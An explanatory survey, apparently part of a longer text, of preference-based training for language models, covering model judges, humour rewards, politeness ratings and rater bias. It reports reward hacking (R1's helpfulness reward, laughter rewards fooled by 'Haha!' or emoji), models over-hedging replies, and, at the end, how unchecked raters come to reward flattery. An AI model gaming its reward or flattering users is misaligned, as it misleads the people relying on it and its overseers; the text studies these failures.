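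Written instructions required the judge to write its own answer first, then use it to find mistakes in the two answers it was comparing. It next had to consider whether they were helpful, relevant, concise and, where appropriate, creative, and to look for missing information. It then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being "significantly better", through a tie, to the second being "significantly better". A separate reward model for safety was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines.

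Model judges have biases, such as favouring the answer they see first. DeepSeek-V3 therefore judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order each time, and the researchers averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the same answer comes first all four times in one pair out of eight. The researchers also made sure that the preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall, which guards against the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues had found. They ended up with 66,000 pairs.

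The evidence for this judge comes from R1's last stage of training, when its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. But the judge on both tests is also a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek-V3's instructions followed ArenaHard's format. A model trained to score well with one such judge will probably score well with another, whatever people think of its answers. Votes from people are more convincing, and on 24 January 2025 they placed R1 in a tie for first with two other models on Chatbot Arena, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. However, that result reflects all of R1's training, so it doesn't show how much the model judge contributed.

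The same training also produced reward hacking. As the score from the helpfulness reward model rose, performance on programming contest problems fell. Guo and colleagues dealt with this mainly by stopping early, and used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They conclude that longer reinforcement learning remains an unsolved problem for tasks without a reliable reward. They still relied on people to help create examples for the model to imitate on these tasks.

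Judging an answer is much easier for a model that is given the correct one, because it only has to check whether the two match. Guo and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3 this way, to decide whether a solution agreed with a reference answer when simple rules could not. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' passage task was not given the correct answer.

Automatic checks also vary in quality. A program rewarded for passing the two easiest tests can still be wrong. DeepSeek had a language model generate test cases for its programming problems, then discarded the tests that correct programs failed and selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect programs. This worked because people had already submitted thousands of correct and incorrect solutions to such problems.

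Most of what people want from a machine has no comparable set of right and wrong answers. In 2026, Torne and colleagues still needed annotators to judge whether a robot had served toast hygienically.

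## Humour: training on judgements that people do not share

Two people can understand a joke equally well and still disagree about whether it is funny. Neither is mistaken, so more careful rating won't make them agree. Annotators rating a robot that serves toast may also weigh speed and hygiene differently, but they can usually agree on whether it dropped the slice.

### Why jokes are hard to demonstrate and to rate

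A recording of how to insert a memory card stays useful however often a robot repeats the movement, but a joke depends partly on surprise, so a model that reproduces one perfectly offers little to a listener who has heard it before. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) cite a 2023 experiment by Jentzsch and Kersting, who collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that over 90% were repeats of the same 25.

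Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, see a conflict between humour and imitation itself. A punchline has to surprise the listener, but a model that always picks the most likely next word will tend towards endings that many people have already used.

Good jokes from one setting can also be bad training examples for another. Ajayi and Mitra trained a model to write jokes about news headlines, then trained it further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian. Its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means the earlier version would win about 92% of direct comparisons with the later one. Ajayi and Mitra blame the comedian's reliance on live delivery, which a transcript leaves out.

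Ratings depend on circumstances in the same way. A joke about this week's news may mean nothing in a year, and people enjoy the tenth joke about cats less than the first. Ratings also depend on who is listening. In *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people aged between 18 and 70 rate each of 10,000 short texts. The programs that competing teams trained on these ratings were good at detecting whether a text was meant to be funny, but were worse at predicting which texts the raters would disagree about.

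### Mistakes and differences of taste

Suppose everyone in an audience would, on reflection, find joke A funnier than joke B, but each rater answers carelessly and picks A only 70% of the time. If five raters vote independently, the majority picks A with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

With 15 raters, the probability rises to 0.95. Random mistakes cancel out, so a researcher can get closer to the right answer by paying for more raters.

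Now suppose that half the audience prefers A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is 0.55, and it stays at 0.55 however many people the researcher asks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between two jokes is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first:

- in the first half, log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20
- in the second half, log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39
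- in the pooled votes, log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

A reward model trained on the pooled votes learns that A is slightly better. This is quite accurate for the votes as a whole, but nobody in the audience has that slight preference. An agent that maximises this reward will tell A to everyone, although half of them would usually prefer B.

Pooling can also favour a joke that is nobody's first choice. Suppose joke C comes second in both halves:

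| Comparison | First half | Second half | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| C over A | 33% | 77% | 55% |
| C over B | 82% | 45% | 63.5% |

Joke C wins both of its pooled comparisons, so a model trained on them learns to tell C, even though the first half of the raters prefers A and the second half prefers B.

We can't tell from the pooled votes which kind of disagreement produced them, because an audience whose members were all nearly indifferent could also give 55%. Asking each person twice would separate the two cases. Indifferent raters would repeat their answer 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while the divided audience would repeat it 75% of the time. This test is awkward with jokes, since a joke is less funny the second time and a rater may remember the first answer.

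### Eight years of votes on cartoon captions

The largest collection of such votes comes from *The New Yorker*. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, readers send in thousands of captions, and visitors to a website rate them as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released over 250 million of these ratings, covering more than 2.2 million captions, in *Humor in AI*.

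A typical week brings about 7,000 captions and between 500,000 and a million ratings, which would be roughly 70 to 140 ratings per caption if they were shared equally. Instead, the website uses a bandit algorithm, which shows captions more often if they have a better chance of being the funniest. According to slides by Zhang, Jain and colleagues, the leading captions get 1,000 to 5,000 ratings and those unlikely to win get fewer than 100. The average scores at the top of the ranking are therefore much more precise than the rest. If the three answers count as 1, 2 and 3 and have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the average is 0.07 with 100 ratings and 0.011 with 4,000.

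This precision applies only to the average. A caption averages 2 if everyone finds it somewhat funny, but also if half the voters find it funny and half find it unfunny.

Zhang, Jain and colleagues used the ratings to train language models to write captions. Besides RLHF, they tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, π = π₀ exp(r/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

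r = β log(π / π₀) + β log Z

For two captions of the same cartoon, Z is the same and cancels out of the difference. The Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer caption A to caption B then depends only on the policy:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log[π(B) / π₀(B)]

DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices more probable under this formula. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred caption and halving that of the other gives d = 0.14 and P = 0.53. The calculation is simpler than in RLHF, but it rests on the same assumption that one scale of funniness accounts for everyone's choices.

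Neither DPO nor RLHF worked especially well. Zhang, Jain and colleagues compared groups of captions by how funny they were overall and by the best caption in each group. DPO improved the best caption compared with a model without such training. RLHF did worse overall than best-of-N selection, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring of several captions from an unchanged model. GPT-4 and Claude, among the strongest language models of the time, also wrote worse captions than the top human contestants.

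### Matching the experts at ranking captions

Judging captions is a separate skill from writing them, and early models were poor at it too. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) tested whether models could pick which of five captions belonged to a cartoon. The best model that worked from the image chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Later models, including versions of GPT-4, reached about 67% accuracy at picking the funnier of two captions for the same cartoon, when one ranked in the top ten and the other around 1,000th. Random guessing would score 50% on this second task.

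Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, raised this to 82.4% and described the result as expert-level. They first dealt with two other possible causes of error. GPT-4o had written the text descriptions that stood in for the cartoons, and 89 of 379 were faulty, including one that described a snake swallowing an animal as a turtle. The researchers had these descriptions corrected and added explanations of each joke written by a stronger model, o1-preview.

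They then told the model whose taste to imitate, such as that of a literature student, a lawyer or the contest's founder. The best of nine personas improved GPT-4o's score from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs, a gain of six correct answers that could easily be luck. On the full set of 1,000 test pairs, GPT-4o scored only 67.3% even with its best persona, worked examples and the explanations.

Training on the voters' preferences made a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues drew 20 pairs of captions from each of 279 contests, 5,580 in all, and trained GPT-4o to name the caption that had ranked higher. They tested it on 100 other contests. The harder test used captions ranked in the 30s and just above 300th:

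| Who chose | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30s against about 300th |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o trained on preferences | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The experts were cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, and the best was Bob Mankoff, who created the contest. Zhou and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the trained model beat him, but their figures put it slightly behind. The experts judged only 50 cartoons, so the majority vote has a standard error of about five points. The trained model is about as accurate as these experts, but there is no good evidence that it is better.

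"Accurate" here means agreeing with the website's voters. The experts chose captions by their own taste, so an expert with unusual but consistent taste would score lower, while the model had trained on votes from the same crowd whose ranking determined the correct answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a few thousand comparisons can teach a model the average taste of one audience. It doesn't test whether the model can predict what a particular reader will find funny, and the results on harder pairs suggest that even the average is difficult to predict when the gap between captions is small.

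### Imitation against preference training

*HumorGen* compares the two kinds of training on the same jokes. Ajayi and Mitra had two large models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in six comic styles such as the cynic and the anxious overthinker. Another model, Llama 3.3, compared the jokes in pairs and ranked them. The researchers then trained a small model with 7 billion parameters in three ways:

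- Imitation used the ten highest-ranked jokes for each prompt, 12,000 in all.
- DPO continued from the imitating model with 6,000 pairs, each matching a joke from the top five with one from the bottom five.
- O-GRPO, a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO, also continued from the imitating model and used all 24 jokes, with more weight on the better ones. The jokes and their scores stayed fixed, so the model never learned from its own attempts.

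Preference training didn't beat imitation on 400 new prompts. Llama rated the imitating model 1,128, the DPO model 1,124 and the O-GRPO model 1,071. The small model had started at 643, and GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1,336. A second judge rated DPO slightly above imitation, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant under either judge.

This is weaker evidence against preference training than it appears. The imitation data consisted of the jokes that Llama preferred, so it already contained much of the information in the comparisons. All the preferences were also Llama's, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether comparisons made by people would have helped.

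Ajayi and Mitra attribute O-GRPO's poor result to its lopsided scores. A few excellent jokes raised the average for each prompt and left most of the others below it, so, they argue, training mainly punished weak jokes. A simpler reason may lie in their formula, which gives each joke a weight proportional to e^A, where A is the joke's advantage. This weight is always positive, so the model learned to imitate the bad jokes too, only less strongly. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, which flattened the weights, the result got much worse, as this explanation would predict.

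### Agreement beyond chance

Three people also compared 60 pairs of jokes from these and other models, without knowing which model had written them. All three agreed on 19 pairs (31.7%). If they had chosen at random, they would have all agreed on a quarter of the pairs (2 × 0.5³), or 15, on average, and on 19 or more about one time in seven.

Krippendorff's alpha is a standard measure that corrects for this:

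α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of pairs of raters who disagreed about an item, averaged over the items. Dₑ is the share expected if the same votes were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When three raters split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. This happened on 41 of the 60 items, so Dₒ is 41/60 × 2/3 = 0.46. If each position on the screen got about half the votes, Dₑ is 0.5 and alpha is about 0.09.

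Ajayi and Mitra report an alpha of 0.412 and call the agreement moderate. Their figure counts Llama as an additional rater, but this can't explain why it is so high. Llama's answers matched individual votes 52.4% of the time, so including them gives an alpha of about 0.07 under the standard formula. Even if Llama had always matched the majority, alpha would have been at most 0.32.

The low agreement is more striking because the researchers had picked these three from 12 candidates partly for agreeing with each other in a trial. All 12 were postgraduate students of computer science or artificial intelligence, a narrower group than most audiences. Many of the pairs compared similarly good models, which makes disagreement more likely, and 60 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Each of the three judged each pair only once, so it is impossible to tell whether they had different tastes or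 hardly any preference.

Llama's choices matched the human majority on 58.3% of pairs. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance. The two model judges agreed far better with each other, putting the 15 models in nearly the same order. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard that also relies on Llama, found clear differences between most of the models it compared, and Llama ranked its own jokes only eighth. So Llama doesn't seem to favour its own jokes, but neither that nor consistent rankings would show that it judges humour as people do.

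### A competition with human judges

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for joke-writing systems, part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Systems had to write short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for moving images. Each text joke had to refer to a recent headline or include an unusual pair of words, so that memorised jokes would be useless. People chose between two jokes at a time, and the organisers turned the choices into ratings.

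Thirty-seven teams took part. Some used reinforcement learning, others used comic personas or theories of humour, and many generated a lot of jokes and picked the best. The organisers' entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt, tied for first place in every part of the competition. SemEval's *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) explains that ties arise because a system's rank depends on how many others are significantly better. So no system was reliably funnier than the simple prompt. Small differences may still exist, but inconsistent votes make them hard to detect.

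Tikhonov and Ivanov shared first place in English and Chinese. They think current models can already write good jokes and the hard part is recognising which one an audience will like. Their system had three leading models produce 50 candidates for each prompt, then used a model of human preferences to choose among them. To build that model, they had a language model describe how the jokes in each training pair differed. They grouped the descriptions into 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay, and fitted weights to the features to predict people's choices.

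The tie with the simple prompt is a poor result after so much selection. But Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to use votes from the trial phase to adjust their preference model to the competition's judges. The rules of the final phase didn't allow this, so they had to rely on the taste of a different audience.

### Comparisons instead of scores

SemEval relied on comparisons, as did Tikhonov and Ivanov, but many studies ask for scores. For example, *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) had 12 people rate cartoon captions from 1 ("not funny") to 5 ("very funny"). Its own method averaged 3.51 on one collection of cartoons, and the next best averaged 3.11. One rater's 3 may mean the same as another's 4, and a rater's standard may drift during a long session. A comparison avoids both problems because the rater applies the same standard to both jokes.

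Tikhonov and Ivanov tested the same idea in their preference model. In one version, a language model scored each joke separately on the 17 features. In the other, it compared the two jokes to identify which had more of each feature. They used three collections of human preferences: votes on Reddit, choices by paid assessors recruited through the company Scale AI, and 2,543 comparisons from their own website, Humor Arena. The version that compared jokes predicted people's choices better on all three, with 83% against 63% for Reddit, 64% against 58% for Scale AI and 77% against 45% for Humor Arena.

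These results call for caution because 45% is worse than a coin toss. A third version, in which a language model picked the better joke directly, scored between 32% and 41%. Reversing answers that were wrong this often would beat chance, so the low scores may reflect a flaw in the test, such as counting unusable answers as errors. The advantage of comparisons is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

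Comparisons don't remove differences in taste. Even if every rater in the earlier example compared A and B carefully, the pooled rate would still be 0.55. Unlike scores, comparisons also don't show whether either joke is funny at all. Visitors to Humor Arena could answer that both jokes were good or both bad, but Tikhonov and Ivanov left those answers out of the training data. A model trained this way can learn which of two bad jokes is better without learning that it should tell neither.

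### A separate model for each audience

If the two halves of an audience have different tastes, the direct solution is to learn a separate reward for each half. In the earlier example, telling A to the first half and B to the second would give people their preferred joke 85% of the time, compared with 55% if everyone hears A.

Tikhonov and Ivanov's results show how much a preference model can lose when it moves to a new audience. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of one trained model on all three collections:

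| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit predicts Reddit's votes better than any other model, but it is almost useless on the other collections. The groups who rated the jokes may have different tastes. But the collections also contain different jokes, and a joke on Reddit may get more votes because it was posted at a busy time of day. Having different groups rate the same jokes would be a cleaner test of whether their tastes differ.

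Such a test needs information about the raters. Meaney (2020), in *Crossing the Line*, proposed recording raters' demographic details and grouping the ratings by them instead of averaging over everybody. However, age or nationality is only a rough guide to what someone finds funny, and two people of the same age may disagree about the same joke. Grouping people by how they rated earlier jokes would be more direct, but it requires many ratings from each person.

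Splitting the data also leaves less for each group. If the comparisons from Humor Arena were divided equally among ten audiences, each would have about 254. Zhou and colleagues needed 5,580 pairs for a single audience. Their failure with personas suggests that describing an audience to a model is a poor substitute for collecting that audience's votes. They see the cost of gathering enough preferences from every culture and group as a serious obstacle.

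### Laughter as the reward

Laughter is an attractive alternative to ratings because it is immediate and doesn't require people to fill in a form. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to use predicted laughter to make a language model good-humoured in ordinary conversation. Two language models work together on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. One follows a schedule for when to tease, joke, complain or point out something odd. The other, which is being trained, is told only to reply naturally in a sentence or two.

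Larson first tried to measure surprise. A program predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, and converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The actual reply passed if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist. Larson then tested the measure on replies whose words had been shuffled. Thirteen of 50 shuffled replies passed, compared with 12 of 50 witty ones.

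A fluency check, based on the probability a language model assigned to the text, separated the shuffled replies from real ones perfectly. But a reward combining this check with the surprise measure also rejected some witty replies and failed further tests of whether it tracked humour, so Larson abandoned this approach.

The second reward came from an audience model, which continued the conversation as the other participant. After each reply, the program calculated the probability that the audience model would begin its answer with laughter. If L is the natural logarithm of that probability, the score is

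T = max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

averaged over the conversation. A one-in-a-million chance of laughter scores 0.25, and a one-in-a-thousand chance scores 0.62. The logarithm lets the reward distinguish between replies even when laughter is very unlikely after all of them.

This reward was easy to fool. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised L by 6.36 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the probability of laughter by almost 600. In a conversation with ten replies, a single "Haha!" would raise the average score by about 0.035, more than twice the improvement Larson had set as the training target.

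Larson's countermeasure was to remove laughter from the model's replies before the audience model read them. This left a second loophole, because laughter from the partner also made the audience model more likely to laugh. It raised the next reply's score by about 0.10, whatever that reply contained. GRPO compares conversations within a group, so it would reinforce those in which the partner happened to laugh.

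Larson therefore removed laughter from the copy of both speakers' text that the audience model read. Eight common cues, including "lol", "hahaha" and two emoji, then had almost no effect. Three other emoji and "xD" still raised L by 4.4 to 5.6 because they were not on the list of cues to remove.

Larson planted these cues to test the reward, and there was no sign that the model discovered them during training. The cues that still worked were very rare in about 150,000 of its replies. The tests show that the reward could be hacked, which is a weaker finding than the Atari agents' collapse under a frozen reward model.

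The countermeasure may also have had a drawback. The revised reward does not account for a partner's laugh, which can be real evidence that the previous reply was funny, or for laughing along, which can be part of being good company.

### What training on predicted laughter achieved

Larson trained the model in three runs, each continuing from the last. The reward also included points for staying on topic and not repeating earlier replies, and a penalty for formatting errors. These are the changes relative to the original model:

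| Run | Weight on predicted laughter | Combined score | Laughter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | +0.059 | almost none |
| Second | 0.6 | +0.026 | +0.003 |
| Third | 0.6 | +0.090 | +0.009 |

Only the third run trained with laughter removed from both speakers' text. When Larson rescored the second run's conversations with laughter removed from both sides, the run's small gain in laughter shrank from 0.0032 to 0.0001. The third run fell short of the target of 0.015, and so did two repeat evaluations of the same model, one by only 0.0002.

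The combined score multiplies four factors:

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures repetition, and B is 0 if any reply contains a Chinese character or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. A rise of 0.009 in T adds less than 0.005 to the third factor, so humour accounts for very little of the third run's gain of 0.090, and there is hardly any evidence that the model became funnier. Much of the gain came from avoiding scores of zero, which fell from 184 to 110 in 1,000 conversations.

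Larson also did not ask a panel of people whether they were amused. The closest substitute was a comparison with a scorer trained on the *New Yorker* ratings. This scorer could rank captions for new cartoons, but in conversation it tended to give higher scores to the replies that the audience model rated less likely to get a laugh. Larson then read pairs of replies that the two ranked differently and agreed more often with the audience model. These judgements reflect one person's taste, and in the pairs where Larson had no preference, neither reply was funny.

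## Politeness: training on judgements that depend on the situation and the judge

Many disagreements about politeness disappear once people know who is speaking to whom, whereas disagreements about a joke usually persist however much people learn about it. The same person can think "Swap seats with me?" is a normal thing to say to a friend on a train but rude to say to a stranger, so a rater who sees only the sentence has to guess the situation.

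### One request, three wordings

Most research on politeness starts from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose book *Politeness* (1987) explains it through the idea of face, the public image that people want others to respect. Face has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish to act without others imposing. A request threatens the negative side because it asks the hearer to give something up.

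Speakers can soften a request in two ways. Positive politeness strengthens the relationship, for instance with thanks, a compliment or a friendly greeting. Negative politeness makes the imposition seem smaller, with an apology, a hedge such as "possibly", or an indirect question that makes it easier to refuse. In Brown and Levinson's account, a request needs more softening when the two people are less close, the hearer has more power over the speaker, or the favour is larger.

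Suppose a rater scores three wordings of the train request from 1 (out of place) to 5 (just right). The numbers are invented:

| Wording | To a friend | To a stranger | To a superior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Swap seats with me?" | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| "Sorry to bother you, but would you mind swapping seats?" | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| "I wondered whether you might possibly be willing to swap seats, but please don't worry if not." | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |

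The friend gives the last wording a 1 because such formality between friends sounds cold or sarcastic. If the researcher records the wording but not the hearer, a reward model can only learn each wording's average score across hearers. It then always gives the second wording the highest reward, and a policy trained on it talks to friends as if they were strangers. Recording the hearer would raise the policy's average score from 4.0 to 5.0. One rater could have filled in this whole table, whereas a joke that divides its audience needs a separate model for each group.

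### What copied examples teach

Demonstrations can have the same gap. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked 257 people in the United States to rewrite office emails from Enron to sound more polite for work. The 2,346 rewritten emails had 26% more words than the originals, and programs that measure style rated them as more formal, more positive and slightly less certain. The writers used "please" more often, but thanks, positive words and indirect greetings increased more. On a scale from 1 to 5, other participants rated the originals 2.8 on average and the new versions 3.6.

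These are good demonstrations of how to make an email more polite, but nobody had to keep an email short for a close colleague or make one blunter because a deadline was near. A model that imitates the rewrites can learn which words polite emails contain, but it has no examples of when to leave them out. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, observe that most programs for generating polite text have concentrated on isolated features, such as hedges and "please", rather than on choosing between them to suit the situation.

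Such features are unreliable even within a single sentence. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected ratings of requests that people had made on Wikipedia and on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. On their scale the average request scores 0, and the standard deviation is 0.7. These are the average scores of Wikipedia requests that contain each marker:

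| Marker | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could you" or "would you" | | 0.47 |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 |
| "Can you" or "will you" | | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |

Raters tend to view requests favourably when "please" is in the middle of a question and unfavourably when it starts a sentence, where it usually introduces a command. A model that had learned only that polite people write "please" could easily put it in the wrong place. The table doesn't measure the effect of adding a word, though, because requests with "please" in the middle probably often begin with "could you", which raters like anyway.

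Polite words can also carry an insult. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) had a language model search for remarks whose politeness other models would misjudge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with sarcasm under a courteous tone, and Llama 3.3 70B with condescension mixed into facts. The search kept only the questions that models got wrong, so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are. Newer models have since replaced these two models.

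### How far raters agree

The Stanford Politeness Corpus contains the ratings that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues collected for 10,957 requests. Each request has two sentences, and the second is the question. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all living in the United States, rated each request by moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because some people use the ends of a slider more than others, the researchers subtracted each worker's average from that worker's ratings and divided by the worker's standard deviation. They then averaged the five results for each request.

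They then sorted the requests by score into four equal groups and counted how often all five raters had come down on the same side, polite or impolite:

| Source | Least polite quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62% | 8% | 3% | 51% |
| Stack Exchange | 37% | 4% | 6% | 46% |

Five people tossing coins would all agree 6% of the time, so the ratings of the middle half look like guesswork. Sorting requests by score explains part of the contrast, because a request that all five raters call polite tends to end up in the top group. But when the researchers assigned scores at random, full agreement stayed below 20% in every group, so raters clearly agree about very polite and very rude requests.

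The researchers also trained a program to tell the most polite quarter from the least polite quarter, leaving out the difficult middle. On Wikipedia it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the average of three new raters. On Stack Exchange, a program trained on that site was right 78.2% of the time. The program trained on Wikipedia was right only 67.5% of the time there, so some of what it had learned about politeness evidently applied only to Wikipedia.

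Raters had to imagine that every request was an email from a co-worker. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but it leaves out the real relationship between sender and recipient. On Wikipedia, for example, some editors are administrators and can block other users. The researchers used their program to score about 31,000 requests and found that editors who later won election as administrators had been more polite than other editors. After winning they became less polite, as Brown and Levinson predict for people who gain power. A rater who imagines a co-worker will mark down a brisk request from an administrator, even though the recipient may have expected that tone.

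### Age, education and country

The answer also depends on who is rating. Pei and Jurgens had 506 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, rate the original and rewritten Enron emails. They collected 25,042 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used for the jokes, was 0.43.

Every older age group rated the same emails 0.08 to 0.31 points more polite than people aged 18 to 25 did. People with a college degree gave ratings 0.15 lower than those whose education ended with high school, and Black participants gave ratings 0.19 higher than Asian participants. Women's ratings were only 0.04 lower than men's. For comparison, rewriting an email raised its rating by 0.8.

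These differences are less certain than they look, because the analysis accounts for differences between emails but treats the 50 or so ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. The ten age groups average about 50 raters each. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of 0.1, about three times what the analysis reports. With this larger error, a difference of 0.3 would probably still be statistically significant, but one of 0.08 would not.

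As with jokes, a rater's age explains very little of the disagreement. An alpha of 0.43 means that the variance among ratings of the same email is 57% of the variance across the whole collection. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the variance within an email is 0.57, and the differences between ten equally large age groups would account for about 0.01 of it.

People sometimes disagree about tone because they understand a word differently. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked 23 people in Britain and 26 in the United States to read short conversations and judge how strongly the speaker meant phrases such as "quite boring" or "very helpful". British readers took "very" to be stronger than American readers did. They took "quite" to be weaker, but only in negative descriptions, so "quite boring" is a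 milder complaint in Britain. The study found no reliable difference for "slightly", "kind of" or "extremely".

To test whether politeness was the cause, the researchers showed the same descriptions to other people but attributed them to a narrator, who has no listener to offend. The difference for "very" disappeared, but the one for "quite" remained. A further 40 people rated how polite the speakers were, and the British and American ratings were highly correlated. Machino and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a listener who assumes that speakers want to be informative, kind and brief. Letting the weight on kindness differ between the two countries did not improve the model's fit. The fit improved when "quite" could have a different meaning in each country, and also when readers could differ in how much they inferred from the speaker's decision to add a word.

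The groups were small, and the results for the two individual words are only moderately strong (p = 0.023 and 0.032, out of five words tested). Still, the results suggest that British and American raters with the same standards of politeness can mark the same reply differently because they understand it differently.

Using a language model as the rater doesn't avoid the problem. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, compared models' ratings with 1,000 of the human ratings of Enron emails. Even when given a few examples, GPT-5.2 was least accurate for raters aged 50 and over. The researchers propose estimating each group's average separately, using a small number of human ratings to correct the model's. If the model's ratings average 3.4, and a dozen people aged 50 and over rate a sample of the same emails 0.3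 higher than the model does, the estimate for that group is about 3.7.

Their program also requests more human ratings from the groups for which it predicts the model's error will be largest. For people aged 50 and over, this reduced the error from 16.3 to 11.2 percentage points, while spreading the ratings evenly reduced it to 13.6. Averaged over all three age groups, however, the even spread gave a slightly lower error (6.4 against 7.1 points). The method estimates a group's opinion of a whole collection of emails, whereas training a chatbot requires a judgement of each reply.

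### People preferred the models' manners

Zhao and Hawkins compared how people and language models handle the same delicate situations. In each scene, one character asks for another's opinion of a performance, such as a presentation. The scene includes the second character's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and usually that character's aim, which is to be informative, kind or both. The researchers collected replies from 156 people and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Another 156 people then chose between human and model replies.

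They preferred the model's reply 66% of the time. They preferred it most often when the speaker wanted to be informative (72%) and least often when the speaker had no stated aim (58%).

Yet the models hedged too much by human standards. When a performance was good, people mostly praised it without hedges or indirect phrases, while the models kept using them. In a separate test with a fixed list of answers, the models also sometimes softened bad news when the speaker's only aim was to inform. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will take hedged praise for disguised criticism, but they did not test this.

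This resembles the train example, in which the average favours the wording for strangers. Missing context can't be the whole explanation, because the models were given the scene. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that developers' efforts to prevent harm have trained the models to avoid imposing even when people would rather build rapport.

Raters did not seem to mind the hedging. The replies they chose and rejected used much the same politeness strategies. When both replies came from a model and only one suited the stated aim, raters chose the suitable one 75% of the time, so they must have paid some attention to the scene, although the researchers guess that they ignored it and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Perhaps raters used the scene to rule out replies that were plainly wrong and chose among the rest by tone. In either case, a reward model trained on these choices would have reinforced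 the models' existing style, including the unnecessary hedges.

### When the pleasant reply is false

A reply can also be pleasant because it is untrue. Suppose that someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An honest reply has an accuracy of 1.0 and a pleasantness of 0.2, and a flattering reply has 0.3 and 0.9. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and pleasantness a weight of 0.3 arrives at these scores:

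- honest: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76
- flattering: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48

The honest reply wins. Now suppose the rater knows nothing about business, cannot check either reply, and credits both with an accuracy of 0.8:

- honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
- flattering: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83

This rater still cares more about accuracy than about pleasantness, but prefers flattery because it is more pleasant and the rater sees no difference in accuracy. The real gap in accuracy is 0.7, and the rater would have to notice more than 0.3 of it to prefer honesty.

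If the chatbot words its honest reply more kindly, the reply's pleasantness rises to 0.6 and its score to 0.74, which is still less than 0.83.

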